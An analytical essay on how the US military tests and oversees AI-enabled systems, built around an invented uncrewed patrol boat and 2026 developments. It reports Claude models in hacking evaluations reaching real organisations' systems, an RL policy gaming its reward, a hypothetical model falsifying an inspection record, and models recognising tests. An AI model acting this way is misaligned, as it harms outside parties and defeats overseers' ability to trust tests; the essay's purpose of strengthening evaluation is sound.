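Suppose the navy tests both versions of the boat's vision component on the same 10,000 recorded images. Version 4 classifies 9,400 correctly and version 5 classifies 9,550. Version 5 corrects 300 of version 4's mistakes but makes 150 new ones, 90 of which involve dinghies at dusk. A supervisor who learned to trust version 4 at dusk could easily miss them. Testers should therefore list every image on which the two versions disagree, and set limits on the most dangerous kinds of mistake as well as on the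 total.

They should next rerun the old encounters in the simulator, including mission 23, and then repeat the most important ones at sea. The developer made two changes at once, so passing the mission 23 test would not show that both work. The boat might avoid the inflatable because it now recognises that craft, even if the new stopping rule is faulty. A run with an unfamiliar craft would test the rule on its own.

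Old test images become less useful as the developer sees them. If engineers trained version 5 on the frames from mission 23, it may succeed on those frames only because it memorised them. The manual suggests letting the independent dataset that testers withhold grow over time. In practice it has to grow, because testers use up some of it each time they show the developer pictures to explain a failure. Even a good regression test covers only what people already thought to check, so testers also need some new missions to look for new behaviour.

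### How much old evidence still counts

The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems expects evaluators to draw conclusions about more than the version they tested, and advises keeping test data from throughout development. It gives no formula for weighting the older data.

A sensible first step is to separate the evidence by subject. Results for the hull, the engine and the radio link apply almost entirely to version 5, because the developer did not change those parts, but results for the stopping rule do not. Evidence about supervisors partly applies, since they will be reacting to a boat that behaves slightly differently.

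To estimate the collision rate of the whole boat, the navy has to choose how much weight to give missions by earlier versions. Suppose version 5 completes 20 missions without a collision. If each of the 60 earlier missions counts fully, the total is equivalent to 80 clean missions, and the 95 per cent upper limit is 3.7 per cent per mission. If each counts as half a mission, the limit is 5.8 per cent, and if none counts, it is 13.9 per cent. Replaying old recordings through version 5 can help to justify a weight, provided that its behaviour differs only in the ways the developer intended. As with the developer's simulations, the navy should fix the weight in advance and report the limit with and without the old data.

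Inherited evidence also counts for less with each release. If the navy halved the weight at each release and ran no new missions, the original 60 missions would count as only 7.5 after three releases, and the limit would be 33 per cent.

### Continuous evaluation, or fielding first

These difficulties are the main argument for evaluating a system throughout its life. A test of 60 missions covers one short period, while ten boats each sailing one mission a day would complete 3,650 in a year, under conditions that no test director chose. Kapusta and colleagues conclude that any declaration of confidence in an AI-enabled system must depend on continued work to maintain it.

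The objection is that a promise of later testing can become an excuse for skipping earlier testing. Suppose the boat collides on 2 per cent of missions. Ten boats sailing daily would have a collision every five days on average, so monitoring would reveal the problem within about a week, but by then people in another craft may have been hurt. Withdrawing boats from service is also harder than delaying them would have been, because commanders rely on them and the programme has spent its money.

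The framework by Kapusta and colleagues does not fully answer this objection. It requires stakeholders to accept a documented case before fielding, which is a real safeguard, but it sets no minimum performance and assigns no roles. A programme under pressure could set a very low standard and still follow every step. The paper is also openly meant to speed up fielding.

No known public record shows a military monitoring a fielded AI-enabled system for drift and reports the alarms raised and what people did about them. Militaries may keep such records secret, but outsiders cannot assume that the method works just because guidance recommends it. Until there is better evidence, continuous evaluation should supplement testing before fielding without replacing any part of it. The navy could decide in advance what result version 5 must achieve before it sails, how much to budget for later tests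 and which officer can withdraw it.

### Alerts, shutdowns and earlier versions

When monitoring finds a problem, the mildest automatic response is an alert. For the boat, a slow rise in unidentified craft could trigger a message to the test agency, while a craft inside the minimum gap should trigger an alarm at the supervisor's desk. If both alerts went to the supervisor, the weekly statistics would distract her from emergencies.

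Disengagement goes further by taking control away from the software. It is safe only if it leaves the boat in a safe state. Cutting the engine may be right in open water but wrong in front of a ferry. The hypothetical boat might do better to slow down, steer away from traffic and hand control to the supervisor, but it would need a fallback if the radio link had failed.

The navy can also go back to an earlier version. People already know how the old version behaves, but they also have to remember its faults. Suppose version 5 starts misclassifying dinghies, and the navy restores version 4 across the fleet overnight. Version 4 still has the faulty stopping rule from mission 23. If the navy lifted the speed cap when version 5 arrived, the fleet would now be running the faulty rule without the cap that had protected against it.

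The old version may not run properly. If the navy has since fitted a camera with a different image size, version 4 may reject the images, or stretch them and miscalculate distances. Supervisors who joined after the change may never have worked with version 4. If some boats miss the rollback, boats that look identical will behave differently in the same harbour.

The navy should therefore treat a rollback as a new configuration and test it in advance with the current camera, display and crews. Each entry in the hazard log should list the software versions it applies to, so that an officer who restores version 4 also restores the speed cap. If no earlier version is safe enough, the boat can switch to remote control or stay in port.

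## Generative and reinforcement-learning systems

So far, the invented patrol boat's AI has been a vision component that learned from labelled pictures, a kind of AI that DoD Manual 5000.101 covers. Suppose the navy now adds a language model ashore to answer the supervisor's questions and draft patrol reports, and replaces the hand-written steering rules with a policy that learned by trial and error in a simulator. The manual excludes both kinds of AI until test procedures for them mature. The US military has not waited for those procedures. It reportedly used a generative model during a war in 2026, and an AI agent flew one of its F-16s that summer.

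### What testers can still apply

Excluded programmes must still undergo operational testing, because the manual's parent instruction and the federal statutes still apply. They are exempt from the rules written for AI, including the duty to document unexpected behaviour. Testers can follow those rules voluntarily, but some suit the excluded systems better than others.

| What the manual asks for | The boat's vision component | A commercial language model |
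|---|---|---|
| A record of unexpected behaviour | Compare the log with written predictions | The same, but testers must also read what the model writes |
| Evidence that users notice and react | Insert anomalies into the video | Insert false statements into reports |
| Accuracy, precision and recall | Count the correct labels | Works only for questions with one right answer |
| Test data that share nothing with the training data | Take new pictures of the harbour | Hard to confirm if the developer trained on much of the internet |
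| Access to the model and its training data | Write it into the contract | The vendor may sell only the use of a running service |

The manual still tells planners to account for hallucinations, which makes most sense when a covered system takes its input from a generative one. Suppose the language model adds a nonexistent sandbank to a patrol report, and the navy's planning software routes the boat around it. The boat's testers would have to account for the false sandbank, but the manual would not require anybody to test the language model.

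### Claude in the Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, which Palantir develops for the US military, generates possible targets, matches them with munitions and assesses strike damage. In March 2026 several news organisations reported that the military was using Anthropic's language model Claude within Maven in the war against Iran. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them by importance and supplied their coordinates. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

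The reports agree that the military used Claude but disagree about what it did. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) draws on the journalist Shashank Joshi to argue that Claude does not recommend targets directly, but helps Maven's other models and modules work together and gives the operator a simpler interface. A commentary in War on the Rocks says Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. As of 5 March, the Pentagon had not clarified the matter, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

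Testers would need to know which account is right. If Claude only summarises other modules' output, testers can compare each summary with its source. If it ranks targets, they have to judge the ranking, and experienced officers may disagree about the right order.

A strike can have a terrible outcome without any unexpected behaviour by the AI. During the campaign, a Tomahawk missile killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. According to Defense One, a preliminary Pentagon investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One infers that planners were generating targets faster than they could check them. If so, each component may have behaved as its designers predicted, but with outdated data, and a log of unexpected behaviour would have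 been empty. Testing the whole unit at wartime speed, with some outdated entries planted in the database, might have revealed the problem.

Little public test data exists on the system's reliability. War on the Rocks cites 2024 evaluations in which Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. Those figures predate the Iran war and concern object recognition, so they are of almost no use in assessing Claude.

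### Thirty days to adopt a new model

In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) told its Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of public release. The ability to meet this deadline was to become a primary criterion for buying models. The department also accepted that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

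The memorandum's position on testing is less clear. It calls for eliminating "blockers" to activities including test and evaluation, which, read literally, would make testing easier. But the same sentence also includes "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that testing is itself an obstacle. The memorandum creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute. The testing manual is one such requirement, but it allows only DOT&E to grant exceptions for the most closely watched programmes. The memorandum does not settle whether the board or DOT&E would prevail.

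Thirty days is enough for some kinds of test. If the navy in the example wanted 299 scripted runs of its language model, a computer could probably finish them in a day, and a reviewer who spent ten minutes on each would need about 50 hours. Trials with people are harder to fit in. A trial with unannounced anomalies needs new sailors for every version, so if each trial used 20 sailors and a new model arrived every two months, the navy would need 120 sailors a year. It could ease the problem by releasing each model first for tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as drafting routine letters, and testing it longer before using it to plan patrols.

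The department has moved quickly to widen access. In May it signed agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. On 31 August it announced that Grok and ChatGPT were joining Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil, its staff portal (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Demonstrations have been slower. The strategy's priority projects were due to show initial results by July, but War on the Rocks reports that the department missed the deadline.

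Rapid adoption makes it more important to monitor systems after deployment. GAO auditors surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project in service, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty.

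### AI agents in the cockpit

On 16 July 2026 DARPA (2026), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced that an AI agent was controlling a modified F-16 in test flights at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The U.S. Air Force had begun flying the modified aircraft in June to check that they were safe with the new equipment, and handed control to an agent in July. Aerospace America reports that a test pilot took off, gave control to the software and resumed control to land. The programme's eventual goal is combat between groups of aircraft beyond visual range.

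These were experimental flights, not operational tests. DARPA's announcement leaves it unclear how the agent learned to fly. If DARPA used reinforcement learning, a common way to train such agents, the manual would not cover the agent even in a later operational test.

Like the range safety officer on the patrol boat, a pilot who takes over early prevents testers from seeing what the system would have done next. Waiting longer gives them more evidence but increases the risk.

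In another trial, a Lockheed Martin AI agent with no readable rules flew the X-62A, an experimental aircraft, through manoeuvres to evade simulated missiles. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force's X-62A aircraft hosts Lockheed Martin's tactical AI* describes a "fly-fix-fly" approach, in which engineers replayed the flight data in simulation to understand the agent's behaviour. This is a good way to find faults early. But if the engineers changed the agent after every flight, each flight would have tested a slightly different version, so the results could not be combined into a failure rate for the final one.

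### Why prediction is harder

According to the Department of Defense, comprehensive testing is feasible only when testers can describe a system's performance envelope, and so estimate what happens between the points they test. Unlike a boat's distance from another craft, requests to a language model have no natural scale, so no one can say which request lies halfway between two others.

Many requests also have no single right answer. In an invented case, the supervisor asks for a summary of the night's activity near the fuel jetty. The model writes six accurate sentences but leaves out a dinghy that stopped there for four minutes. An intelligence officer would call the omission a serious failure, while a harbour master might call the summary suitably short. Testers can list in advance the facts any acceptable summary must contain, but only for nights whose events they already know.

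Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, and the outputs of many models are rarely repeatable, according to a presentation by CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre. Suppose one sailor in the invented navy asks which craft near the jetty "need checking" and gets one name, while another asks which "look suspicious" and gets four. Testers can adapt metamorphic testing to this problem by phrasing one question in 20 ways. They also have to repeat each phrasing to separate the effect of the wording from chance. At ten runs per phrasing, a single question takes 200 runs.

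Models that use tools can carry an error through a long chain of actions. Suppose the navy's language model plans the next day's patrols in 50 steps, which include reading the forecast, checking fuel and maintenance records, and booking boats. If each step is right 99 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all 50 steps are right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Real chains may do better, because the model sometimes corrects itself, or worse, because later steps rely on earlier ones.

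A chain can also end in actions that nobody authorised. When no boat is available, the navy's model might mark an overdue engine inspection as complete so that the booking goes through. A tester who checked only whether the patrol plan was full would record a success. To catch the false entry, the tester would have to compare every action with a list of what the model is allowed to change.

The main difficulty with reinforcement learning is that a policy can learn to exploit its reward, a form of specification gaming. Suppose the simulator rewards the invented boat for each craft it finds, and counts a dinghy as a new find each time the dinghy re-enters the camera's view. The policy learns to turn away from the dinghy and back again, over and over. On the water, the supervisor sees the boat swing from side to side for no obvious reason. Testers cannot look up a rule that explains the swinging,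 so they would need to examine the reward, which the developer may treat as a trade secret.

### What civilian tests revealed in 2026

Civilian tests in 2026 showed how long such behaviour can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models being tested for hacking skills had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had reached the internet from or through an outside company's test environment.

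Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest incident to April. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a similar breakout, and identified all three incidents by the next day. It told the affected organisations on 27 July. The first incident therefore went unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026) reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusion either.

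Anthropic had kept the evidence in its logs but found it only after another company's disclosure prompted a search. To find such evidence sooner, military testers could routinely search their records for a few specified events, such as any contact with a system outside the test.

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the delay. In October, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) described a proposal to make large AI contractors report unprompted autonomous actions and other concerning behaviour to the Pentagon within seven days of discovering that an issue was material. For a contractor in Anthropic's position, the seven days would have started in July, not April.

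The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. That is 8.2 per cent of runs, with a 95 per cent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 per cent if the runs are independent. Dividing the 19 actions by 122 would give nearly twice that figure, which would be misleading because some runs had more than one action.

Anthropic found its three incidents among more than 141,000 runs, according to PBS News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026), a rate of about 0.002 per cent. That is nearly 4,000 times lower than the institute's figure, but the two rates measure different things. Anthropic looked for evidence that models had reached the internet from tests that should have prevented it, and in most runs the models may have had no way to do so. The institute chose which kinds of unsanctioned action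 to count and used a much smaller set of runs.

Neither figure measures how often this behaviour would occur in military use. A model that plans patrols has different tasks, permissions and safeguards from one in a hacking test, and an instruction to attack a practice target may itself make intrusion more likely. The incidents show that such behaviour is possible and that a test team can overlook it. The navy would have to run the model in the invented harbour, with the tools it will have in service, to estimate how often it would happen there.

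### Models that recognise a test

Even a realistic trial may mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. If the model also behaves differently when it detects a test, good behaviour in the trial is weak evidence of how it will behave in service.

Suppose the navy's language model completes 299 test runs without an unsanctioned action. The 95 per cent upper limit on the rate of such actions would normally be 1 per cent per run. But if the model recognised 80 per cent of the runs as tests and behaved well only for that reason, only about 60 runs would provide evidence of how it would behave in service, and the limit would rise to 4.9 per cent. If it recognised every run, the navy would have no such evidence. Making the tests harder to recognise would help much more than adding runs of the same kind.

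*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) measured how well models recognise tests by asking them directly whether 1,000 prompts and records of interactions came from tests or real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models of the time, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

The models in this measurement answered a direct question, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is in one. The score also does not show that a model would act on what it recognised. Several generations of models have appeared since 2025, so newer ones may score higher. Military testers can learn more by giving a model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and comparing its actions. They can also search its written reasoning for remarks about being in a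 test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it there.

The opposite mistake, taking reality for a simulation, is also dangerous. Mexico Business News reports that in the Anthropic incidents, all three models wrongly assumed they were still in a simulation and proceeded. A military model that has spent months in exercises could make the same error with real orders. Making tests more realistic reduces the other problem but may worsen this one, because a model that often encounters realistic simulations has more reason to mistake reality for one. Strict limits on what the model can access protect people in both cases.

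### The tools the Pentagon asked for

On 11 March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence asked companies for tools to test AI. The programme, called MYSTIC DEPOT, has two parts, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an ‘evaluation harness’* (2026). The harness is software that connects to any vendor's model, runs tests, scores the results and monitors the model continuously. The benchmarks are sets of government tasks with agreed scoring, for work at unclassified, secret and top secret levels.

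The request includes automated attacks on the model, simulated network failures and tests that vendors cannot easily game, which address several of the difficulties above. According to ExecutiveGov, the harness should also support testing agents, and companies should use open models to set baselines. Military Times' *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (2026) reports that evaluations must show whether people and AI together do better than either alone. The invented navy would therefore need to compare patrol plans made by the supervisor, by the model and by both together.

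Benchmarks can miss unexpected behaviour because they score only the tasks that somebody thought to write. A model could falsify an inspection while producing an excellent patrol plan, and its score would not change. To catch this, the test harness would need to record every action the model took, and someone would need to read a sample of the records.

The department started with few benchmarks of its own. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* reports that only about 2 per cent of benchmarking studies relate to defence, and that most of those concern cyberattacks or biosecurity. It notes that the Chief Digital and AI Office has published detailed testing guidelines, but without a working collection of benchmarks for military tasks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* says that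 enforceable safety benchmarks are also lacking, especially for open-ended uses.

No public guidance on operational testing of generative AI appears to have followed the March request. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered standardised testing methods, but a War on the Rocks commentary observes that it did not name a responsible office or direct funding for assurance. The commentary, written after the July deadline, found the department still relying on vendor-supplied benchmarks.

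### Extending the manual or writing new rules

The strongest reason to extend the manual now is that its most useful duties apply however a model was trained. A tester can document unexpected behaviour, check whether sailors notice it and monitor the system in service without understanding the training method. Waiting for procedures to mature is somewhat circular, since testers develop them largely by testing. An extension would also settle how the manual applies to mixed systems such as the boat.

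Those who prefer separate rules can argue that some duties transfer badly to generative and reinforcement-learning systems. A vendor may refuse to hand over its training data, and a percentage of correct answers is a poor measure of a summary. If the department imposed requirements that programmes could not meet, they would seek waivers from the Barrier Removal Board, which meets every month. The two kinds of system also differ from each other. Testers of a language model need methods for checking varied wording and permissions to use tools, while testers of a steering policy need access to the reward and the simulator.

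The arguments apply to different parts of the manual, so the department could act on both. DOT&E could limit the exclusion to the clauses on datasets, model metrics and access, and keep the duties to record behaviour, evaluate safety and test how users react for every kind of AI. Separate procedures could follow as the methods improve. Testers of the hypothetical boat would then have to log its unexplained swings immediately, even if nobody yet knew how to test the policy that produces them.

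## Who does the tracking, and who sees the results

In the invented example, the record of mission 23 has 17 fields. It may be half a sentence by the time it reaches Congress, because people shorten it at every step and most of them have some reason to leave out the awkward parts.

| Who holds the record | Possible reason to play it down | Access that testers need at this step |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Payment, future orders, rivals who might hear of the fault | Raw logs, training images, every version of the vision model |
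| Programme office | Schedule and budget | The full list of faults from earlier tests, and contract rights to the data |
| Operational test agency | A service chief who wants the boats, or mistakes in the test itself | Logs of every mission, including those a safety officer stopped |
| DOT&E | Too little time, or pressure to support fast fielding | The agency's data, and secure rooms in which to read it |

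The test agency can miss a fault even if everyone in this chain is honest. The developer's engineers can add the missing label, mark the fault as closed and pass on an accurate list of open faults that no longer includes it. The agency would not learn from that list that the boat once chased its own escort. Testers therefore need the logs themselves and the right to run old versions of the model.

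The contract affects how much the developer writes down. If the navy pays a bonus for a low number of anomalies, the developer will probably record few. The navy could instead pay for complete logs and check them against its own video from the shore. If the video shows ten odd turns and the log contains four, the navy withholds the payment. It should also buy the rights to the data while several companies are still competing, since a developer that has already won can charge a high price for them.

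The test agency is independent of the people who buy the boat, but it answers to the head of the navy and may have its own mistakes to hide. A test director who had approved the coxswain's orders on mission 23 might prefer to blame the man's seamanship and say little about the boat. Someone from outside the test team should read the record before the director closes it.

These incentives will matter more if DOT&E keeps the promise in its March 2026 annual report to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Testers would see faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix. But evaluators who use the contractor's data would depend on the contractor's decisions about what to record.

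### DOT&E after the cuts of 2025

On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut staff and stop work that the law did not require. In his memo, quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), he claimed that a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions". He expected to save $300 million a year.

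The order cut the office's authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. Only 106 of the 126 had been filled, so fewer people were lost than posts, though the loss was still severe. The total had risen to 45 by September 2025, according to Military Times, and was still 45 in January 2026, according to GAO. The naval section, which would oversee the hypothetical patrol boat if DOT&E oversaw it at all, fell from 15 posts to 6 and then rose to 8.

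DOT&E also reduced the number of programmes it oversees. Its list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then fell from 265 to 173 in fiscal year 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Its annual report describes the change as a review against set criteria, such as cost, congressional interest and importance in combat. The shorter list did not make up for the lost staff. There were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts, nearly six when staffing was lowest and nearly four after it partly recovered. These ratios are rough, because the posts include administrators and leave out military staff.

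DOT&E's coverage is thinnest for fast-moving programmes. The "middle tier of acquisition" pathway lets the services prototype and field weapons quickly by skipping some of the usual steps. In February 2026, DOT&E oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of them. Its action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO's auditors that the services could use this pathway to avoid certain operational and live fire tests. If the navy bought the patrol boat this way, DOT&E might never see the record of mission 23.

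The remaining officers have also had trouble getting test data. The Institute for Defense Analyses manages the department's raw test data under contract, and the order ended its support. Officers had no access to the central data for about two months, just as they were taking over programmes from departed colleagues, according to a GAO briefing quoted in a letter that the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published on 12 August. They also lost some of the secure rooms where they work on classified programmes. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository for test data.

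The reorganisation also abolished DOT&E's deputy director positions and gave their duties to more junior officials. The deputies had belonged to the Senior Executive Service, which gave them a standing roughly equal to a two-star general's when they dealt with the people who buy weapons. A programme manager may find it easier to refuse a more junior official who asks for the logs of a stopped mission.

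The reorganisation eliminated two directorates, including the one responsible for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. DOT&E has since promised to overhaul its testing manuals, presumably including the one on AI. It will do so without that directorate, which, judging by its title, was the best suited to the work.

Action officers told GAO that the cuts had raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls, but the auditors did not identify a case in which this had happened. The officers are well placed to judge the risk, though losing colleagues may have influenced their view. GAO acknowledged that the changes had streamlined some processes. It is too early to expect a confirmed case, since an undocumented shortfall is discovered only when something goes wrong in service. A report that Congress ordered on how the reorganisation affected testing could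 have provided more evidence. It was due within 60 days of the passage of the 2026 appropriations act, but DOT&E had not submitted it by May 2026.

### The Responsible AI Division

The Pentagon has another, much smaller group concerned with the safe use of AI, the Responsible AI Division of the Chief Digital and AI Office, which is also thinly staffed. Unlike DOT&E, it doesn't judge whether weapons are fit for combat. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, reports that officials described the division's task as speeding up adoption by building trust through assessment, testing and monitoring. They said it should also remove policy barriers, which could conflict with that work.

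In February 2026 the division had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The figure covers only the division, though some headlines could give the impression that it covers the whole Chief Digital and AI Office. The department reported 378 uses of AI that month.

The shortage has disrupted the division's council, where different parts of the department discuss problems with AI. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and four of the department's components told GAO that they had difficulties during that time that joint work could have eased. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April 2026. Officials told GAO they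 were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to address staffing and give the council a charter, but KJZZ reports that it had done neither by 22 October.

### What reaches Congress

DOT&E's annual report is the main place where Congress can read about many programmes at once. The March 2026 edition has separate entries for several uncrewed aircraft, including the MQ-25 Stingray, which will fly from carriers, the MQ-4C Triton, and the Army's Air Launched Effects, which other aircraft release in flight. Each entry is two or three pages long, which is enough to describe a serious surprise but too short to include a log of events. A senator who wanted to know how often an aircraft did something its testers had not predicted would therefore probably need the underlying test data.

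The report's summary counts systems by whether they were effective, suitable and survivable. The near collision on mission 23 would affect that count only if DOT&E judged that it made the boat unsuitable, and the harmless turn on mission 9 would not affect it.

According to its summary, DOT&E published 28 evaluations in fiscal year 2025 and lacked the data for a full assessment in 10 of them because those systems had gone through only early testing or early fielding. It considered the testing adequate in 16 of 26 cases, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is similar to previous years. Reasons for the shortfalls included a lack of operational tests before early fielding and test articles that did not represent the version troops received.

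DOT&E could assess the effectiveness of 11 systems and found four effective (36 per cent), compared with 53 per cent over the previous nine years. With so few systems, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 69 per cent, so the difference could be due to chance and doesn't show that weapons are getting worse.

### The reports taken off the public website

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website, according to POGO. Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports* cites a Bloomberg report that DOT&E's Director, Amy Henninger, ordered the removal. An unnamed defence official told Responsible Statecraft that the reports had moved to a secure network for authorised staff, but POGO found on 17 August that the files were still on the public site for anyone who knew their addresses. POGO also posted its own collection.

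The Pentagon said it removed the reports because foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses from them (Defense News, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the law requires a version of each report that is unclassified and needs no safeguarding. POGO argued that the removal appeared to break the law, citing a second statute that requires the department to post its reports to Congress on a public website.

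The Pentagon's worry is reasonable in principle. One sentence about a radar that performs badly in rain reveals little, but software could combine hundreds of such sentences into a useful guide for an enemy. Removing the old reports achieves little, though, because anyone who wanted them had years to copy them. Withholding future reports could protect sensitive details, but DOT&E can already put those in a classified version. And as late as May, DOT&E had cleared the list of overseen programmes on its *Publications* page for public release.

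### The dispute over speed

Hegseth defended faster fielding in a November 2025 speech at the National War College, quoted in Military Times: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance that a programme wastes money or delivers something that doesn't work. Operational risk is the danger to troops in the field, who may have to fight with old equipment while testers finish their work. He is right that delay can lead to deaths, and a comparison that counts only the new weapon's dangers is incomplete.

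However, the two risks overlap. If the navy accepts the patrol boat without testing its new stopping rule, it takes an acquisition risk that could also harm a fisherman. Somebody has to measure failure rates to determine whether speed reduces the total danger.

For example, assume that ten crewed boats each patrol once a day and that a sailor is seriously injured on one patrol in 1,000. Replacing them six months later would mean about 1,825 more crewed patrols, with about 1.8 serious injuries. Over the same number of missions, uncrewed boats would cause about 0.4 serious injuries if they injured someone on one mission in 5,000, and about 3.7 if the rate was one in 500. The navy should hurry in the first case and wait in the second. But even at the worse rate, a boat would have an 89 per cent chance of completing 60 missions without seriously injuring anyone, so a short test can't show whether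 the navy should wait. Sailors and fishermen might also disagree about whose injuries to count.

In the June letter about the directive on autonomous weapons, Senator Gallego's office argues that an adversary has a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing a friendly-fire or civilian-harm incident, because countries that host US forces might respond by restricting US access to their bases and airspace. The argument applies to compressed testing generally. If it is right, a fault that occurs by chance on one mission in 10,000 may occur much more often once an enemy has learned how to trigger it. The letter contains no evidence that an adversary has tried this, and the senator's office asks the department whether it has looked into the question.

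Senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons made a broader case on 21 September, writing that recent events had made them worry the Pentagon was putting adoption and "experimentation" ahead of governance.

Part of the dispute rests on the assumption that testing causes delay. If a tester had asked in the design phase what the boat would do about a moving craft, an engineer could have changed the stopping rule in an afternoon. GAO's December 2025 recommendations on involving testers early are based on similar reasoning, but according to Warren and Norcross, the department had not acted on any of them by August.

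### A shared database, and the example of aviation

The manual provides no shared database of unexpected behaviour, and the US military is not known to have one. Civil aviation has had something similar since 1976, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in accounts of mistakes and close calls. NASA removes the names and publishes many of the accounts, so a pilot at one airline can learn from a mistake at another.

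The system rewards people who report, so that fear of blame doesn't stop them. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, although the protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. It also helps that NASA, which runs the system, is not the regulator. A military version could give the same protection to the supervisor who pressed stop too late and the coxswain who followed his orders too closely, and an office with no part in buying weapons could run it.

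Developers would be harder to persuade. A pilot can protect a licence by reporting an error, but a company that reports a fault in its classifier may lose the next contract and help a competitor. Immunity from penalties would not remove that risk, and complete immunity would be wrong because the navy needs to hold the company to its promises. The navy could make reporting a condition of payment and penalise the company more heavily for concealing a fault than for having one.

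Secrecy is the bigger difference. Thousands of airliners share a few designs, so NASA can hide who sent a report and still publish something useful. If a navy owns the only uncrewed patrol boat of its kind, an entry reading "patrol boat turned towards an unlabelled inflatable" identifies the boat even without its name. An enemy could also learn from it what kind of craft to send. The Pentagon's argument about combining small facts is stronger for such a database than for its annual reports, because every entry would describe a weakness.

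A practical compromise would give each group a different level of access. Testers in all the services could search the full entries on a secure network. Developers could see general descriptions, such as "stopping rule ignored the other craft's speed", without the name of the system. The public could see how many events each service had recorded and how many remained open. Even the general descriptions would have been useful to the patrol boat's engineers if another team had already made the same mistake.

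Public databases can't fill the gap, because they include only what becomes public. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards with AI-written summaries. Its entry *Pentagon Removes Public Access to Weapons Testing Reports Over AI-Driven Security Risks* (2026) covers the removal of DOT&E's reports, in which no AI system malfunctioned, but a drone that swerved on a closed test range would appear only if somebody talked to a reporter.

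A military database would not show how often unexpected behaviour happens, because people decide what to report. A service with 200 entries may have worse systems than one with 20, or its crews may just be more honest. If officials ranked programmes by their number of entries, people would soon report fewer events.
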